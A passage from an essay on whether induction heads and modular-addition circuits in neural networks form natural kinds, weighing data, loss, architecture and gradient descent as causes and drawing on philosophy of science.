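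Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern among heads in a single layer. Each of the eight second-layer heads learned the task when they disabled the other seven throughout training. The head that learned fastest by itself was also the first to emerge, and the strongest, when all eight trained together. But the others emerged in a different order. The second to emerge in the full network had been the third slowest by itself, perhaps because the strongest head affected what the others gained by learning. After training, the network scored about 98% both with only its strongest head and with every head except that one.

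### Does it have to be gradient descent?

All of these networks learned by some form of gradient descent, so we can't tell from them whether another way of searching for good weights would also produce induction heads. Comparisons between forms of gradient descent are also scarce. Musat and colleagues trained their two-layer and three-layer networks with plain gradient descent, and their five-layer networks with AdamW, which gives each weight its own step size based on its past gradients. Induction circuits formed under both, but the tasks and the number of layers also differed, so we can't tell whether the update rule affects how often the circuits form or how strong they become.

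Some researchers doubt that gradient descent matters much for what networks learn. They argue that simple solutions fill more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search that finds a good solution will find a simple one. Suppose one solution works whenever 10 particular weights have the right sign, and another requires 20. If the signs are random, the first solution fills 1/2¹⁰ of the space and the second fills 1/2²⁰, so the first is about a thousand times larger. Picking weights at random until the network worked would nearly always produce the first solution.

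Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) support this view in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*. They estimated the probability that random weights fitting the training data compute a given function, and found that it correlates closely with how often gradient descent finds that function. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained small image classifiers without gradients. One of their methods drew random weights until the network fitted a small training set, and the resulting networks classified new images about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

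These studies are about what a network computes, but a natural kind of circuit also depends on how the network computes it. Two networks can give the same outputs with very different parts inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks from an evolutionary search, in which people repeatedly chose the images they found interesting, with networks that gradient descent trained to produce the same images. The outputs were nearly identical, but the evolved networks were organised much more cleanly inside. The evolutionary search also had no fixed target image, so the update rule may not be the only cause of the difference.

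None of the three studies tested transformers for induction heads. The argument from volume could still be right about transformers, since a circuit with many possible locations fills more of the weight space than one with a single location. Testing this directly in the 28-quantity network would take little compute. A researcher could choose the 28 numbers at random, keep the choices that give a low loss, and count how many rely on α, β and γ. If nearly all did, gradient descent would seem to be one convenient way to find a circuit that other searches would find too.

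### Gradient descent as a homeostatic mechanism

Gradient descent comes closest of the four candidates to homeostasis in the everyday sense, because it responds to the state of the network. When Şahin and colleagues reset the matching heads, training kept producing new ones. But it restores a low loss rather than the heads themselves, and under their attention penalty the network learned another way to copy. When another strategy predicted the data better in the long run, training removed in-context learning altogether. The cluster persists only while it is the easiest available way to lower the loss.

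This also limits **specificity**. The dynamics explain why the parts of the circuit develop together and why the change is sudden, and neither follows from the final loss. But they don't explain why a matching head copies instead of suppressing. Under HAPAX, the same update rule strengthened suppressing heads because they lowered the loss.

There is little evidence on what happens when gradient descent is removed, because no one has replaced it with another search method and then looked for induction heads. Clamping changes the course of training but not the update rule.

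The cluster seems stable across random seeds, and induction circuits have formed under both plain gradient descent and AdamW. The cluster seems less stable as training continues, at least in the artificial tasks where in-context learning fades. Anyone who claims that gradient descent produces the cluster therefore has to specify how long training lasts and what kind of data it uses.

**Independence** is easier to achieve here than for the other candidates, because a programmer can change the update rule without changing the text, the loss or the layers. The existing explanations don't isolate the update rule in this way. The factor that describes how memorising holds back induction consists entirely of frequencies in the data, and the three competing circuits exist only because the architecture has three layers. Both results describe what gradient descent does with particular data and a particular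 architecture, so we can't use them to separate the update rule's contribution from that of the data and architecture.

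## What happens when a task allows several different circuits?

Small networks trained on modular addition are useful to compare with language models because researchers can change only the architecture or the random seed while keeping the data and objective the same. In addition modulo 59, for example, 50 + 20 gives 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. The network receives two numbers, a and b, as tokens and must pick the right answer from 59 possibilities. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions, so researchers train the network on some and test it on the rest.

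### Adding with waves

The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input shows that 12 comes after 11. Many trained networks nevertheless arrange the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number t sits at an angle of 2πkt/59, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. A network can use several such circles to score each possible answer c:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

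Every wave in this sum equals 1 when c is correct. A single wave can solve the task, but only by a small margin. With frequency 17 alone, 11, the correct answer to 50 + 20, scores 1, while 18 scores 0.99. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. With all three, the score for 11 rises to 3, the score for 18 falls to 0.56, and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

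The task doesn't favour these three frequencies. If we replace every number t with 2t (wrapping around at 59), every correct sum stays correct, but each wave changes its frequency. Because 59 is prime, we can turn any frequency into any other by choosing the right multiplier. So the data and the objective can't explain why a network uses 17 instead of 16. If the starting weights don't favour any labelling of the numbers, all 29 distinct frequencies should be equally common over many runs.

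### What recurs across seeds

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this idea to other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. For example, S₅ consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the waves described above.

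Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks combine a and b in three steps:

1. They convert a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. They multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. They score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is highest when c = ab.

For rotations, this trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), where n is the modulus, so the wave method is a special case.

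The researchers trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and found signs of this algorithm in every network. In the one S₅ network they examined in detail, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores, and keeping only that part lowered the test loss by 70%.

Networks varied in which representations they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. Over 50 seeds on S₅, they most often learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Some learned five-dimensional representations, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues took this variation as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

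Networks also learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one that would have performed better with weights of the same overall size. The training objective alone doesn't explain this, so the path training takes may matter too.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S₅ and on shuffles of six objects. They concluded instead that the neurons sort shuffles into cosets, equal-sized sets that divide up the group. For example, all the shuffles that move the object in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

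Suppose the network must compute the result of shuffle b followed by shuffle a. One neuron helps determine whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1.

1. Shuffle b moves that object to some place from 1 to 5. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on the place.
2. Shuffle a moves an object to place 1 from some place from 1 to 5. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on that place.
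3. The two numbers cancel only if both places are the same, which is when the object ends up in place 1.

The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A positive output rules out the move, but a zero could mean either that the numbers cancelled or that their sum was negative. Another neuron with the signs reversed can detect the negative sums. Twenty-five such questions, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained also had at least two neurons that tracked whether shuffles were even or odd.

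The two accounts are more similar than they look. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 depend only on which object ends up in place 1, and they add up to zero. Any function with these two properties is a combination of entries in the standard representation's matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues' method would classify this coset neuron as a standard-representation neuron. The remaining dispute is whether the network multiplies matrices or matches cosets. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) with reconciling the two descriptions. In this case, the apparent variety came at least partly from how researchers described the networks.

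### How much the task fixes in advance

Jeong and colleagues asked whether they could predict what a network would learn from the group alone. They used a symmetry of the task: combining a with another element on its left, and b with another on its right, changes the answer predictably, so the task is the same except for its labels. They proved that the only subspaces of the embedding space (where the network encodes elements) that respect this symmetry are those built from whole representations. To solve the task, the representations in the subspace must also distinguish all the elements. For S₅, the two smallest subspaces that qualify each have 16 dimensions out of 120.

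The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find either subspace, so Jeong and colleagues tested whether it does. Their networks memorised the training questions within 390 steps but typically took 64,050 steps to answer new ones. Confining the embeddings to one of the predicted subspaces cut that to 150 steps. Choosing different training questions at random changed the delay by tens of thousands of steps but didn't change the subspace where the network ended up. Confining the embeddings to a representation that doesn't distinguish between some elements also limits accuracy. For example, if the embeddings encode only whether each shuffle is even or odd, accuracy can't exceed 1 in 60.

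This is the most direct evidence that the task limits what these networks learn. Within those limits, the seed still affects what a network learns. The two smallest subspaces are the same size, and some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks also learned larger representations than they needed.

### Clocks and pizzas

The architecture may determine how a network uses its circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a transformer could solve modular addition by adding angles, a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It relies on identities such as

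cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network therefore has to multiply quantities derived from a by quantities derived from b, and attention can do this.

Zhong and colleagues discovered another method, the Pizza, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. It averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires an absolute value, to treat both ends of the line alike, but no multiplication. With w = 2πk/59, the scores from one circle are

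Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish the two sums. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

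To test the effect of attention, they blended learned attention with uniform attention:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × uniform attention

In one-layer transformers of a fixed width, low values of α produced Pizzas and high values produced Clocks, with a sharp transition between them. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher α to learn the Clock. They suggest that widening a network improves its linear layers more than its attention. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

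The data and the objective were the same, so this is good evidence that the architecture affects which circuit forms. But the comparison covers only networks that passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Of the transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer passed, and only 6–12% of the deeper ones did. In some that failed, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves. These results suggest that the circular arrangement is less universal than *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) implies by calling it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

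### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

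A neuron that responds to a wave can provide a similar clue. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, numbers that differ by 6 get exactly the same value, so the neuron reveals only the remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, numbers that differ by 6 get nearly the same value. For example, a wave that equals 1 at 0 equals 0.996 at 6. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers to which a neuron gives similar values in this way an approximate coset. A network can identify the answer by combining clues from several frequencies.

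They also proved that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With modulus n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. Multiplying the modulus by 100 raises the number needed only to nine.

McCracken and colleagues tested transformers and networks without attention, each with one to four layers, using many training settings and both prime and composite moduli. Over a wide range of settings, they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, networks more often learned frequencies that correspond to exact remainders, so which frequencies a network learns is not purely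 random when the task gives some an advantage.

The evidence that these networks use waves is strong. The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is weaker. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so finding approximate cosets adds little to finding waves. They also can't explain why one-layer networks without attention or trainable embeddings used about n/2 frequencies, far more than the algorithm needs, or why adding embeddings or layers reduces the number so much. They conjecture that their account extends to all groups, but their support beyond modular addition comes from Stander and colleagues' work on shuffles.

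### Are Clocks and Pizzas really different?

Some of the same researchers later challenged the distinction itself. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, began with the input to a typical neuron in the first layer after attention:

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

Here f is the neuron's frequency, and φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, which shift the two waves. If the two phases are equal in every neuron with that frequency, the neurons encode only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the phases vary independently, the neurons encode both points separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

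They trained at least 703 networks with four designs. The phases were mostly equal in transformers with learned attention, in transformers with uniform attention, and in networks without attention that added the two embeddings together. The phases varied much more in networks that received the embeddings side by side. The researchers also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that it encoded the midpoint too. They concluded that the Clock is theoretically possible but doesn't arise naturally.

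This is a serious problem for the claim that the two transformers use unrelated circuits. The distributions of where their neurons responded most strongly differed by only 0.03, compared with 0.17–0.20 between either kind of transformer and the side-by-side design. But this similarity doesn't make them identical. On Zhong and colleagues' test, which compares how a score responds to changes in each input's embedding, the transformers differed by 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves describe as a very strong difference. Some neurons in the transformers with learned attention also responded directly to a + b, as we would expect from the Clock.

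Architecture matters on either account. Zhong and colleagues hold that attention and width determine whether a network learns Clock or Pizza, while their critics see the clearest divide between networks that combine the embeddings early and those that keep them separate.

### The cause depends on the description

Asking why the circuit recurs can therefore mean several things, and the answer depends on how finely we describe the circuit.

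| What recurs | Where it recurs | What probably explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding with waves | most networks that researchers have analysed closely | the structure of the task |
| Encoding the midpoint or both points | networks with similar designs | the architecture |
| Using frequency 17 | some runs and not others | the starting weights and other random choices |

The first row of the table is the least certain. The experiments used the same data, the same objective and similar training methods, so any of these could explain why waves recur. Jeong and colleagues' theorem makes the task the most likely explanation, since the symmetry comes from the group and not from gradient descent.

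As with the broad category of induction mechanisms, a category that covers more networks supports fewer predictions about each one. A researcher who knows only that a network adds with waves can expect several frequencies, but if she knows that it is a Pizza, she can also predict which pairs of numbers each circle will handle poorly. If a kind were broad enough to include every successful network, she might be able to infer little more from it than that the network can add.

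### Do induction heads show the same pattern?

Induction heads show a broadly similar pattern. The general method recurs in both transformers and Mamba, but the architecture affects which parts carry it out, and the starting weights can determine which layers hold the circuit.

The data play a larger role in induction than in modular addition, because they affect whether a network learns induction at all, as well as what form the solution takes. Every modular addition question requires the network to add, but a language model can predict much of its text without copying. When repetition in the text is too rare or unreliable, induction heads don't form.

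The random choices may also matter less for induction circuits. Two standard induction circuits in different layers do the same thing, whereas two networks with different frequencies respond to different patterns in the numbers. We don't know whether different seeds ever produce different kinds of induction circuit in the same architecture. The evidence of a position-based circuit in GPT-2 doesn't settle this, because the models that Olsson and colleagues trained have a different architecture.

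An experiment like Zhong and colleagues' could test this. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. A researcher could multiply the position vectors by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, train many seeds at each value, and check which circuit supplies the induction heads' keys. If the switch between circuits came at roughly the same value for every seed, the architecture would determine which circuit forms. If different seeds produced different circuits at the same value, the random seed would help determine the mechanism as well as its location.

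## Is any one candidate stable enough to ground a kind?

The table scores the four candidates on removal, specificity, stability and independence.

| Candidate | Removal | Specificity | Stability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition in the data | Good: no heads formed when natural text had too little repetition | Fair: only a head that both matches and copies profits from it, but extreme repetition gave only moderate copying | Fair: it works across ordinary datasets, but the threshold differs between them | Weak: the tokenizer changes how much text repeats |
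| Training objective | Good: without credit for repeated pairs, strong matching heads fell from 12 to 1 | Good when narrowed to that credit: without it, more of the best matchers suppressed | Fair: the drop appeared at three model sizes, all trained on the Pile | Weak: reweighting the loss also changes the effective data |
| Architecture | Good: standard one-layer transformers never form the heads | Fair: it explains the previous-token head, but not why matching heads copy | Fair: it holds for standard deep transformers, but a copying module cut the heads from 13 or more to 4 | Weak: the module also changed the gradients |
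| Gradient descent | Untested: nobody has looked for the heads after another kind of search | Weak: the same rule also strengthens suppressing heads | Good across seeds, though some small networks later lose in-context learning | Good in principle: a programmer can change the update rule alone |

All the removal results come from changes made at the start of training, so they do not show what maintains the cluster. The weak independence scores also mean that the rows may not describe separate causes.

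### Are these four separate causes?

They are separate in the code, but they don't make separate contributions to the finished network. For a single prediction, gradient descent changes the weights by

Δθ = η w Jᵀ(y − p)

Here η is the step size, and w is how much this position counts toward the loss. The vector y has a 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all others, p holds the network's predicted probabilities, and J holds how strongly each weight affects each logit. The value of y comes from the text, w and the form of the error y − p come from the loss, and p and J come from the architecture with its current weights.

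These terms multiply, so if w is zero, or if the network has no weights that could bring in the earlier token, the step contributes nothing to induction, however repetitive the text is. Even the theorem that gradient descent stays inside a small subspace depends on the data, since it requires a sequence to be equally likely after its tokens are consistently renamed.

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), which the geneticist Richard Lewontin first published in 1974, explains why we can't assign shares of a result to causes that interact. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one person only makes mortar and the other only sets bricks in it, measuring how much mortar and how much brick went into the wall tells us nothing about who contributed more.

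Scientists often try to get around this by dividing up variation. For height, they ask how much of the variation across a population goes with genetic differences, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. Lewontin objected that the answer then depends on the population.

Take the earlier example in which induction heads form in 90% of runs with suitable text and a suitable architecture, and never otherwise. Let p now be the share of models trained on repetitive text and q the share with at least two layers, and suppose the two are unrelated. The variation in how often heads form then divides as follows:

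due to text = q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

due to depth = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

In a survey where half the models are trained on repetitive text and 95% have at least two layers, text accounts for about 90% of the variation and depth for 5%. If we swap the two proportions, depth accounts for about 90% and text for 5%, even though the networks work in exactly the same way. In both surveys, the interaction between text and depth accounts for the rest.

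Nearly all real language models have many layers and train on repetitive text, so a survey of them would find little variation to attribute to either cause. Yet removing either one would prevent the heads from forming. Lewontin described the same effect in organisms, where a trait may barely respond to genes or environment within the usual range but respond strongly to both outside it.

He allowed that dividing the variation reveals how causes work, but only when their effects add up, so that changing one cause has the same effect whatever the others are. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, but argues that the standard statistical method is a bad way to measure this.

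### A factorial experiment

Lewontin instead wanted a record of the outcome for each combination of causes, known as a norm of reaction. He plotted data on how well fruit fly larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C, with one line for each version of a chromosome. Many of the lines crossed, so a version that did well at one temperature could do badly at another.

He thought such measurements were impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in several environments. With networks this is easy, since a researcher can reuse the same starting weights under every condition. Three switches would cover most of the interactions at issue:

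- Repetition is high (90% of training passages contain a repeated pair) or low (50%).
- Repeated pairs count toward the loss, or a mask excludes them, as in HAPAX.
- The network has no copying module, or it has one like the module in *Copy-Paste Language Models*.

This gives eight conditions. Running 20 seeds for each takes 160 runs, which should be feasible for a model with a few million parameters.

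The low setting for repetition should not be zero, because the mask would then have nothing to exclude. Aoyama and colleagues also found no induction heads when 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, so a setting that low might leave nothing for the other switches to change. As in the HAPAX study, the researchers would also need control runs that exclude the same number of randomly chosen positions.

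The following results are invented. They give the average number of heads that both match and copy.

| Repetition | Repeated pairs count toward the loss? | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | yes | 12 | 4 |
| High | no | 1 | 1 |
| Low | yes | 5 | 1 |
| Low | no | 1 | 1 |

Without the module, counting repeated pairs in the loss adds 11 heads when repetition is high and 4 when it is low, so the interaction between repetition and the loss is 7. With the module, it adds 3 heads and 0 heads respectively, so the interaction is 3. The module reduces the interaction by 4, so the effect of any one switch depends on both of the others. If the effects were additive, all these interactions would be zero.

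Whether two causes interact can also depend on whether their effects are measured as differences or ratios. Suppose each cause triples the number of heads, so there is 1 head with neither cause, 3 with one and 9 with both. The second cause adds 2 heads by itself and 6 when the first is present, but it triples the number in both cases. Researchers should therefore publish all eight averages, so that readers can calculate interactions either way.

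Epidemiologists have dealt with a similar problem. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) distinguishes statistical interaction, the need for an extra term in a model, from causal synergy. On one definition it cites, synergy exists if some cases require both factors for the effect. Two factors that are each present or absent give four combinations, and the effect can occur or not under each, so a person has one of 16 possible response patterns.

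A researcher can observe a seed's whole pattern by training the same starting weights under every condition. An epidemiologist can't do this with a person, because nobody can both smoke and not smoke over the same 30 years. The researcher could then count how many seeds produce an induction head only when repetition is high and repeated pairs also count toward the loss.

As well as the number of heads, she should record how often matching heads copy compared with other heads, to see whether a switch breaks the link between matching and copying or only makes the heads rarer.

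### Specificity against stability

If stability matters most, gradient descent is a strong candidate for the homeostatic mechanism. Every language model discussed so far was trained with some form of it, and it is the only candidate that responds to damage in the network. Next-token loss is almost as widespread. But both help to produce every circuit in an ordinary language model, so their use in training a new network is no reason to expect matching and copying in particular.

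Repetition has nearly the opposite strengths. It explains why matching and copying are useful together, but it has an effect only above a threshold and in a suitable network.

The best argument for the architecture is that it is the only candidate that explains the dependence on a head in an earlier layer. This holds for standard transformers whatever text they train on. The main objection is that the same transformers can contain matching heads that suppress.

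How specific the objective is depends on how we describe it. "Next-token loss" covers every ordinary language model but explains very little about this circuit. "Credit for predicting repeated pairs" explains much more, but it has an effect only if the text contains such pairs and the network can use them. The narrow description is more specific because it adds this condition, so the cause it describes fails wherever the condition does.

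A single candidate may still be enough for a limited purpose. Among deep transformers that train on ordinary web text and have no copying module, credit for repeated pairs is specific and, as far as we know, fairly stable. That stability depends on these background conditions, which rarely change.

Onishi and Serpico describe a similar choice with gold, whose properties depend on its atomic structure and its temperature. We can treat temperature as a background condition or as part of what defines the kind. An engineer who always trains the same type of model can safely treat the architecture as a background condition, but someone comparing architectures can't.

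### A joint mechanism, or a list of conditions?

If no single cause is both specific and stable, perhaps the homeostatic mechanism is their combination. The evidence suggests that induction heads form when

- the text contains repetition that helps to predict the next token
- those predictions count toward the loss
- the network can combine each token with the one before it, and a later component can use the result
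- nothing else in the network does most of the copying first
- training by gradient descent continues long enough for the parts to develop.

A sceptic could reply that this only lists conditions, as one might list flour, water, yeast and a hot oven for bread, without giving a mechanism. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, quoted by Onishi and Serpico, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The training loop fits this definition, since it makes predictions, measures errors and adjusts weights in a fixed cycle. But the same loop builds every other circuit in the network, so appealing to it makes the mechanism unspecific again.

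A better candidate for the mechanism is the way the circuit's parts reinforce each other as they form. Muşat and colleagues described such a process in their simplified transformer, where the parts develop in a fixed order and strengthen each other's gradients.

However, mutual reinforcement should occur in any circuit whose parts matter only in combination, not just in induction heads. The alternative copying circuit that formed under Şahin and colleagues' attention penalty presumably relied on it too. A joint mechanism therefore needs both the reinforcement, to explain why a circuit's parts develop together, and the conditions on the list, to determine which circuit develops.

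It also needs a boundary. A workable rule is to include a factor if changing it alters how reliably matching goes with copying, and to leave it out if it affects only when the heads begin to form. Batch size and context size affect that timing, so the rule would exclude them if that is all they affect. Craver would point out that this rule reflects our interest in making inferences. That seems acceptable, because researchers still have to discover which factors alter the connection.

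Counting joint mechanisms is harder. In Onishi and Serpico's example, a strict HPC theorist would split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two mechanisms, and would merge major and minor depression if they shared one. Diffusion models meet the conditions for induction with the help of an extra next-token head, and models with smeared keys meet them without a previous-token head. The theorist would have to decide whether these two kinds of model use variants of one mechanism or different mechanisms.

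The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen's way of grouping systems might help. As Onishi and Serpico explain it, systems belong to the same kind if they share dynamical symmetries, which are changes that make no difference to how a system behaves. An idealised induction circuit has such a symmetry. If we consistently replace each token with another throughout a sequence, the circuit copies from the new sequence just as it did from the original.

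But a copying module can have the same symmetry, so this method may group networks by what they do rather than how they do it. A strict version could also divide them too finely. Onishi and Serpico point out that people are allergic to different things, so a kind whose members all had to be indifferent to the same substances might contain only one person. Similarly, trained networks treat some tokens differently from others, and each network has its own exceptions.

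The joint mechanism gives the most guidance about models that nobody has trained yet. Suppose a laboratory is planning three:

- a standard deep transformer for Swahili news
- the same design with a copying module
- a standard transformer for DNA sequences in random order.

A researcher who checks each plan against the list can expect induction heads in the Swahili model and fewer in the model with the module. The DNA model should have none, because earlier repeats there don't help predict the next letter.

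Biderman and colleagues describe a famous prediction of this type. In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and biologists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin worked out what had to exist from the conditions, rather than generalising from earlier examples of the moth. The prediction about induction heads is less exact, because nobody knows how much repetition a new dataset needs.

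### A stable cluster without a mechanism

On Slater's account, induction heads could be a natural kind even if nobody finds the mechanism behind them, as long as some of their properties reliably indicate the rest.

The evidence for this is reasonably good, within limits. Most of the strongest matching heads also copied under the ordinary loss, but not under HAPAX.

Slater allows kinds to be relative to a context. For example, the properties that define a type of cell might go together reliably in a living body but not in a Petri dish. Induction heads would then be a kind relative to standard deep transformers trained on ordinary text with the ordinary loss. He also lets each science decide how reliable the connection between properties has to be, and interpretability researchers have not agreed on a figure.

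A long record of finding the properties together is not enough by itself to show that the cluster is stable. Slater discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in which a roulette wheel lands on red 50 times in a row. If we know that the wheel is fair, the record gives us no reason to expect red on the next spin. A slight difference in how someone spun the wheel could have changed the results. The evidence for induction heads is stronger, because they have kept appearing when researchers changed the seed, the model size and the training text.

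This supports an inference to the Swahili model, since a new language is a fairly small change. It gives little guidance about the model with the copying module until researchers have examined a few such models, after which they could extrapolate without knowing why the heads became rarer. Biderman and colleagues make a similar point about training in general. Someone could predict a property of a new model by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives it. This works until a new model differs in a way the past runs didn't cover.

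### A stable path through training

If the kind is a path of development, as Serpico and Guala propose, its members are networks that go through a similar sequence of changes. Language models fit this fairly well, since their induction heads form at a similar stage of training whatever the seed. But researchers have mostly tracked this in models with similar designs.

This account is less useful before training begins, because an untrained network is not yet on any path. It becomes more useful soon afterwards, when a researcher can check whether the Swahili model is developing previous-token heads on schedule and then predict the rest of the sequence. Biderman and colleagues see prediction from early signals as a step towards intervening in training early enough to change the result.

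Following a network's path through training can also prevent a mistake about the finished network. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond selectively to one class of output. Researchers hoped to use these neurons to help explain how networks work, but the neurons turned out to harm performance. Later work found that they were left over from early training. A feature can therefore recur in finished networks because they all went through the same early stage, even if it no longer does anything useful.

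### Shared ancestry

Most language models share a common history. They use variants of one design, and engineers copy code, settings and tokenizers from earlier projects. Their training text also overlaps. Aoyama and colleagues measured repetition in four text collections, all of which draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Biderman and colleagues note that training data developers have released or described is often at least 90% English.

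This reduces the value of counting models. If the outcomes of n models have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about how common a trait is as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. The survey of 2022 covered 34 transformers. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be worth about two independent observations. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but 34 models from one research group, with similar designs and datasets, are clearly not 34 independent tests.

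Some philosophers think ancestry can make a group a kind. Ruth Millikan (1999), in *Historical kinds and the "special sciences"*, argues that many sciences study historical kinds, whose generalisations have exceptions. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, says that copying or reproduction is central to her approach. Her *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* holds that the interesting higher kinds in biology are generally historical. Slater cites Paul Griffiths (1999) for the idea that a kind can have a historical essence.

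A shared history can support good predictions even if it began with an accident. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, who reports a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. The proposed explanation is that nobody in the small group who crossed from Siberia happened to carry the gene for type B. A doctor could rely on this generalisation for a patient with that ancestry, but not for anyone else. Likewise, induction heads might be common because one successful design happened to favour them and engineers kept copying it.

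We can test how much shared ancestry explains by looking at networks that have less of it. Transformers trained on proteins and on artificial languages also develop induction heads, so the heads can form without similar web text. These networks still share the transformer design. Mamba, which is not a transformer, performs a similar function without attention heads.

Ancestry therefore seems to explain the circuit's form better than its function. Bats and birds inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved flight separately. Similarly, transformers have attention heads because engineers copied a design, but transformers and Mamba may both learn induction because it helps them predict repeated text.

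History explains why so many networks have the same architecture, but the architecture still has to produce the circuit's form in each run. If an engineer who had never heard of transformers invented the same design, we should expect her network to develop induction heads too. A kind defined by shared ancestry would exclude her network, even though we could presumably infer copying from matching equally well in it. This is a good reason to doubt that shared ancestry makes induction heads a kind.

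The historical account fits fine-tuned models better, because they inherit their weights. Slater discusses what Griffiths calls phylogenetic inertia, the tendency of inherited traits to persist. On one picture, a trait lasts until something disturbs it. On another, it wastes away unless selection maintains it. Both can apply to networks. The heads remain if the weights stop changing, but they waste away if training continues with weight decay and they no longer reduce the loss. If weights shrink by 0.1% at each step, as in the earlier example, a weight that nothing maintains falls to about 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps.

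The strength of an inference about an untrained model depends on how much of the usual recipe the model inherits. The Swahili model inherits the design, though not the English text, so a researcher can be fairly confident about it. The copying module departs from the design, and a researcher can't tell from the historical account how much difference it will make. Millikan goes further about kinds that share only a function, arguing that human psychology and robot psychology would have to be different sciences. This suggests that findings about induction in transformers may not carry over to Mamba.

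### Indeterminate, or no kind at all

There may be no fact about whether induction heads are an HPC kind. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, identifies three reasons why Boyd's account can fail to give a definite answer. The account requires members to share a large number of properties but doesn't specify how many. It also doesn't specify how finely to describe the properties or the mechanism.

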